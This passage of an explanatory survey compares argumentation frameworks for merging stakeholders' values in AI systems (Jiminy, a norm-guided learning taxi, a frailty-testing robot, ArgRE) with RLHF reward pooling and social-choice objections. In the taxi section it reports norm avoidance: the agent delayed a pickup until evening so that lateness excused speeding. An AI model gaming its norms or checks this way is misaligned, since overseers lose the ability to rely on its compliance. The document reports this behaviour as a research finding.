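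The 2023 paper has a different case, a smart speaker in Norway that picks up signs of a serious threat to society. The table shows what the speaker could be obliged to do at each stage.

| Stage | Possible sets of obligations |
|---|---|
| Each stakeholder alone | obey the law (law); protect privacy (user); collect data without permission (manufacturer) |
| Arguments pooled | collect data and report the threat; or protect privacy |
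| Norms combined | obey the law, follow the GDPR and report; or collect data and report; or follow the GDPR and protect privacy |
| Precedence rules applied | obey the law, follow the GDPR and report |

Combining the norms makes this dilemma worse. The manufacturer's norms include the definition that a company registered in Norway does business there, and the law requires such companies to follow the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. Together, these norms produce a new argument and a third option. In a variant of the example where the law instead permits such companies not to protect privacy, combining the norms resolves the dilemma. Liao and colleagues leave open which conditions guarantee a resolution.

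Two rules settle the original case. The law takes precedence over the manufacturer when a device collects data, and over the user when there is a threat. Yet the duty to report the threat comes from the user, whose own privacy norm had been blocking it. The speaker follows a data protection law but does not protect privacy, which looks odd. This happens because the designers declared privacy incompatible with reporting but saw no conflict between reporting and the GDPR. A different list of conflicts could have led to a different recommendation.

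The diesel debate would end in the same kind of choice. Suppose the city treasury contributed F (there is no money) and the health department contributed G (health matters more). Pooling the arguments restores the standoff between F and G. Giving the treasury precedence leads to {B, F} and no ban, while giving the health department precedence leads to {A, C, E, G} and a ban. Whoever writes the rules of precedence therefore decides whether there is a ban. Such rules abandon anonymity, which may be reasonable if they follow expertise, but the stakeholders would have to agree on them before knowing which cases would arise.

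Neither Jiminy paper contains an experiment.

### A taxi that learns from its stakeholders

Jiminy tells a system what it ought to do in a given situation. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, uses a modified version to train a system by trial and error. The learner is a simulated taxi, and its stakeholders are a taxi company and the police. After each action, a "judge" checks every norm:

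1. It turns the situation into facts, for example that the taxi has stopped on the road and that there is a parking place nearby.
2. A model of each stakeholder contributes the arguments that these facts trigger for or against applying the norm.
3. The judge pools the arguments and attacks, and computes the grounded extension. If the norm remains undecided, a fixed order of stakeholders settles attacks that run in both directions. If it is still undecided, it doesn't apply.
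4. If the norm applies and the taxi has broken it, the taxi receives a signal of −1.

For example, one norm forbids stopping on the road. The company argues that taxis are an exception. The police reply that the exception does not apply when there is a parking place nearby, so this stop counts as a violation.

The taxi keeps separate estimates of future reward and future violations. It first narrows its options to the actions with the fewest expected violations, then takes the one with the highest expected reward. In one example, stopping for a customer at once would earn 100 points, driving on at 70 km/h would earn 80, and driving on at 50 km/h would earn 60. The first two each break a norm, so the taxi drives on at 50 km/h. Alcaraz keeps the two estimates separate because a large enough reward could otherwise outweigh a violation.

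The test used a ten-by-ten grid and three norms. After two million learning steps, the taxi scored 77 of a possible 79 points without a violation. In a second version, which removed the penalty for waiting before a pickup, it scored the maximum of 140.5, again without a violation, but in a way nobody had intended. It waited until evening to collect its passenger and then drove fast, because a taxi with a passenger counted as late in the evening, and lateness excused speeding. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and devotes a later chapter to reducing it. Just as people can sway a group's decision by misreporting their values, a learning system can sway it by bringing about the facts that trigger a convenient argument.

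The thesis also criticises the original Jiminy for making stakeholders disclose everything they know, since others can use the information against them, so they may supply as little as possible. In the new design, the operator can remove the stakeholder models after training and reconnect them after an accident. An investigator could then see which norms applied at the time. Those norms would not explain why the trained taxi acted as it did, because its decisions come from learned estimates.

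### A robot between a caregiver and a patient

*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) discusses an assistive robot that tests older adults for frailty. If a test goes wrong, the caregiver and the patient may disagree about whether to repeat it. Like MArgE, the robot uses gradual argumentation, giving each argument a strength between 0 and 1.

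Each argument starts with a base score τ. Let E be the total strength of its supporters minus the total strength of its attackers, and let h = E²/(1 + E²). The final strength is

- τ + (1 − τ)h if E is positive;
- τ − τh otherwise.

In one example, the caregiver has two arguments for repeating the test and the patient has one against, that she is short of time. All base scores are 0.5. For "repeat", E is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so h is 0.2 and the strength is 0.6. "Do not repeat" has a strength of 0.4, so the robot would repeat the test. Then the patient loses her balance. This activates an argument about the risk of falling, which has a strength of 0.6, attacks "repeat" and supports "do not repeat". E for "repeat" falls to −0.1, and the strengths become 0.495 for "repeat" and 0.505 for "do not repeat". The robot now decides not to repeat the test, by a margin of 0.01.

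Civit and colleagues developed the arguments with healthcare professionals and patients. They computed the robot's choice for every combination of active arguments, with all base scores set to 0.5, but did not test the decision method in a live trial.

| Who wants to repeat the test | Combinations | Repeat | Do not repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 128 | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| Caregiver | 262,144 | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |

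Much of this caution comes from the arguments about the risk of falling. Without them, the figures in the second row become 39.2%, 49.5% and 11.3%. Every combination counts equally in these percentages, so they describe the design and cannot be used to predict how often real patients would get their way.

A rebuttal counts for much less in this method than under Dung's semantics. Suppose the only arguments are A (ban diesel cars), B (artisans cannot afford new ones) and C (the state can subsidise them), each with a base score of 0.5. Under Dung's semantics, C defeats B and fully restores A. In this method, C lowers B from 0.5 to 0.4, which raises A only from 0.40 to 0.43. Civit and colleagues find the same pattern in their own framework, where arguments that bear directly on the decision have about ten times the influence of those one step further away. A user who wants to win therefore gains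 much more from adding direct arguments than from answering the other side's.

The robot combines the strengths of arguments, and the scores could reflect values if users set them. Civit and colleagues note that caregivers' medical arguments might deserve higher scores, but warn that this could override the patient's autonomy.

### Software requirements negotiated by language models

*ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to negotiate the requirements for new software. Five agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, each defend one goal: safety, efficiency, sustainability, security and privacy, or ethical and legal responsibility. They make proposals, criticise one another's and refine their own. Fixed rules then turn the record of the negotiation into an argumentation framework. A critique attacks the proposal it addresses, and a refinement attacks both the proposal it replaces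 and the critique it answers.

For a self-driving car, the safety agent proposes taking up to 500 milliseconds to check the sensor data. The efficiency agent objects that the car plans its movements every 30 milliseconds. After two refinements, they settle on a fast check within 30 milliseconds, a separate thorough check for unusual cases, and a fallback. Anyone who later asks about the design can trace the attacks back to the original disagreement.

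The framework also returns the original 500-millisecond proposal to the grounded extension alongside its replacement, a result its designers did not want. This happens because the final refinement defeats the first one, which was the only undefeated argument against the original proposal. Cheng and colleagues explain the old proposal's presence as a record of the original intent and merge the two proposals at a later stage, though elsewhere in the paper they list the old one among the excluded proposals. Making every refinement attack all earlier versions would avoid the problem.

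Cheng and colleagues tested the system on five projects, from a self-driving car to a library system.

| Measure | ArgRE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' rating of the justifications | 4.32 | 3.07 without formal argumentation |
| Coverage of the relevant standards | 84.7% | 47.6% to 47.8% for baseline systems |
| Preservation of the requirements' meaning | 94.9% | no significant difference without formal argumentation |

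The ratings are the best evidence here that an explicit framework makes decisions easier to justify. The coverage figures are weaker evidence about the effect of argumentation, because ArgRE also has a separate stage for checking compliance, which the rival systems MARE and iReDev lack. The record of reasons is also incomplete, because the study's measure of how fully ArgRE traces its decisions averaged only 40.9%.

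In the basic version, agents negotiate in pairs and the framework has no cycles, so the grounded and preferred semantics agree. When agents from different pairs may criticise each other, cycles appear and there can be several preferred extensions. One way to choose among them is to add up the weights of the goals behind the accepted arguments in each. The researchers set these weights themselves. Each goal gets 0.2, except in the driving case, where safety gets 0.3 and each of the others gets 0.175. The ranking of values therefore comes from outside the negotiation, as in the first version of Jiminy.

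### What has and hasn't been tested

The systems combine different things, and each needs something further to settle the conflicts that remain.

| System | What it combines | What settles remaining conflicts | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiminy (2019) | arguments | a given ordering of values | worked example |
| Jiminy (2023) | arguments and norms | rules of precedence among stakeholders | worked example |
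| Taxi | arguments about each norm | a fixed order of stakeholders | simulation |
| Frailty robot | strengths of arguments | a tie-break, such as asking the users | computed combinations |
| ArgRE | proposals, critiques and refinements | weights chosen by the researchers | five software projects |

None of these studies had members of a real group submit their own value rankings to a system that merged them and acted on the result. Of these studies, only ArgRE uses language models, and its agents stand for abstract goals, so nobody could report feeling badly represented. The model behind those agents dates from July 2024 and is far weaker than current ones. MArgE, which merges arguments from several language models, was tested on factual claims. The theorems about merging audiences still hold, but they cannot show whether people would accept the decisions or whether a current model would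 apply a collective ranking consistently.

Even a small trial could be useful. Researchers could ask the members of a real committee to rank their values, mark the attacks they accept and state their conclusions, and then have a current model act on each kind of merged result. The members could judge the decisions without knowing which method produced them.

### The comparison with pooled human feedback

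Developers of language models commonly combine people's views in a simpler way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher. The developers then train the language model to earn high scores. The usual formula for the probability that someone prefers answer x to answer y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))),

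where r is the score. If two of the three diesel experts prefer an answer that recommends the ban, the formula fits best when that answer scores about 0.69 higher than its rival. Three experts who all waver, and each choose the ban two times out of three, would produce the same gap. The score therefore does not show whether the group is divided or its members are unsure.

Pooling comparisons in this way also amounts to a voting rule, whether or not the developers intended one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that when people judge by different standards and the data do not record which standard each person used, standard preference learning ranks the options as Borda's rule would. Suppose the diesel experts compare three complete answers, and each expert prefers, of any two, the one that differs from her own conclusions on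 fewer arguments.

| | {B, F} | {A, B, F} | {A, C, E, G} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Expert 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Expert 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Borda's rule rejected the ban when the experts ranked values, but it accepts the ban when they rank answers. Borda totals also depend on which options are on the list, and in this kind of training the options are whichever answers the developers happened to sample.

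Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should decide deliberately who gives feedback, what form it takes, and how to turn it into a collective decision. The methods for combining audiences are possible answers to the last two questions.

An explicit framework lets the group inspect the reasons for a decision. A resident who objects can dispute a particular comparison of values, and the city can correct that comparison without retraining a model. The framework also shows where members disagree, as Experts 1 and 2 do over B's attack on the ban. A reward score shows neither the reasons nor the disagreements. But the framework's explanation is reliable only if the framework produces the decision. A language model that receives the collective ranking only as advice may act for other reasons.

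Someone also has to supply the arguments, attacks and values. Jiminy relies on an engineer who collects norms from each stakeholder, and the frailty robot relies on design sessions with staff and patients. The taxi's stakeholder models were written by hand, although Alcaraz also presents an algorithm that extracts arguments from data. In ArgRE, language models do most of this work. That saves labour but gives the model control over what is debated, and in the diesel debate, changing only the value assigned to F or A was enough to reverse the decision. Pooled feedback needs no such preparation and can cover any question that people can judge. Explicit frameworks seem best suited to recurring decisions with a limited number of arguments, where the people affected are entitled to a reason.

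### Should a system combine values at all?

Some critics would object that any collective answer hides disagreement people ought to see. If an assistant tells residents that "the city" ranks fairness above the environment, they may never learn that one expert in three disagreed. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes alternatives in which a model presents the range of reasonable answers, adopts a particular perspective when asked, or gives answers in the proportions found in a population.

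This objection is strong for a system that informs people, and sets of representative positions are one way to answer it. It is weaker when the system has to act. If the smart home leaves open whether to call the police, the effect is the same as not calling. Even then, the system can publish the members' rankings alongside its decision. This is harder with pooled feedback, which hides the members' disagreement by combining their judgments into a single score before the system acts.

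Zhixuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences represent human values poorly, because preferences leave out much of what values mean to people and because some values may not be comparable on one scale. They think an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those norms.

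Value-based argumentation partly escapes this criticism because it keeps the reasons for and against each conclusion. But it reduces each person's values to a ranking, and a strict ranking forces people to compare values they may consider incomparable. Bench-Capon's original audiences could leave some values uncompared, but this made the answers less definite. Jiminy is closer to what Zhixuan and colleagues propose because its stakeholders contribute norms. However, its program combines those norms without anyone having to agree to the result, and falls back on rules of precedence when the norms conflict. People who negotiate will sometimes fail to agree, and will then need a rule for deciding. Negotiation therefore postpones the problem of aggregation and may make it smaller, but cannot be relied on to remove it.

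The last objection is that no single system can serve everyone fairly. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) uses Arrow's theorem and Amartya Sen's paradox about individual rights to make this argument about human feedback. Sen's paradox needs only two people. Suppose a household assistant can send one health reminder to either Ann or Ben, or send none. Ann has the final say between a reminder for her and none, and Ben has the same right over his.

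- Ann would most like no reminder. If there must be one, she would rather receive it herself than have it bother Ben.
- Ben thinks reminders are useful. He would most like Ann to get it, then himself, then neither.

Ann has a right to have the assistant send no reminder rather than remind her, and Ben has a right to have it remind him rather than send none. But both would rather it remind Ann than Ben. Whatever the assistant does, it overrides either one person's right or a preference they share.

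Mishra concludes that developers should disclose their voting rules and build systems for narrower groups of users. Decentralised value agreements follow the second suggestion, but they cannot help where everyone must share one policy. The theorems show that no rule can meet certain conditions for every possible set of preferences. This does not prove that fair service is impossible, because many actual groups never have the preferences that cause the problem. If Ben did not mind whether Ann got a reminder, for example, the assistant could send it to him without overriding anyone's right or a shared preference. Where there is a real conflict, a person deciding for the household would face it too.
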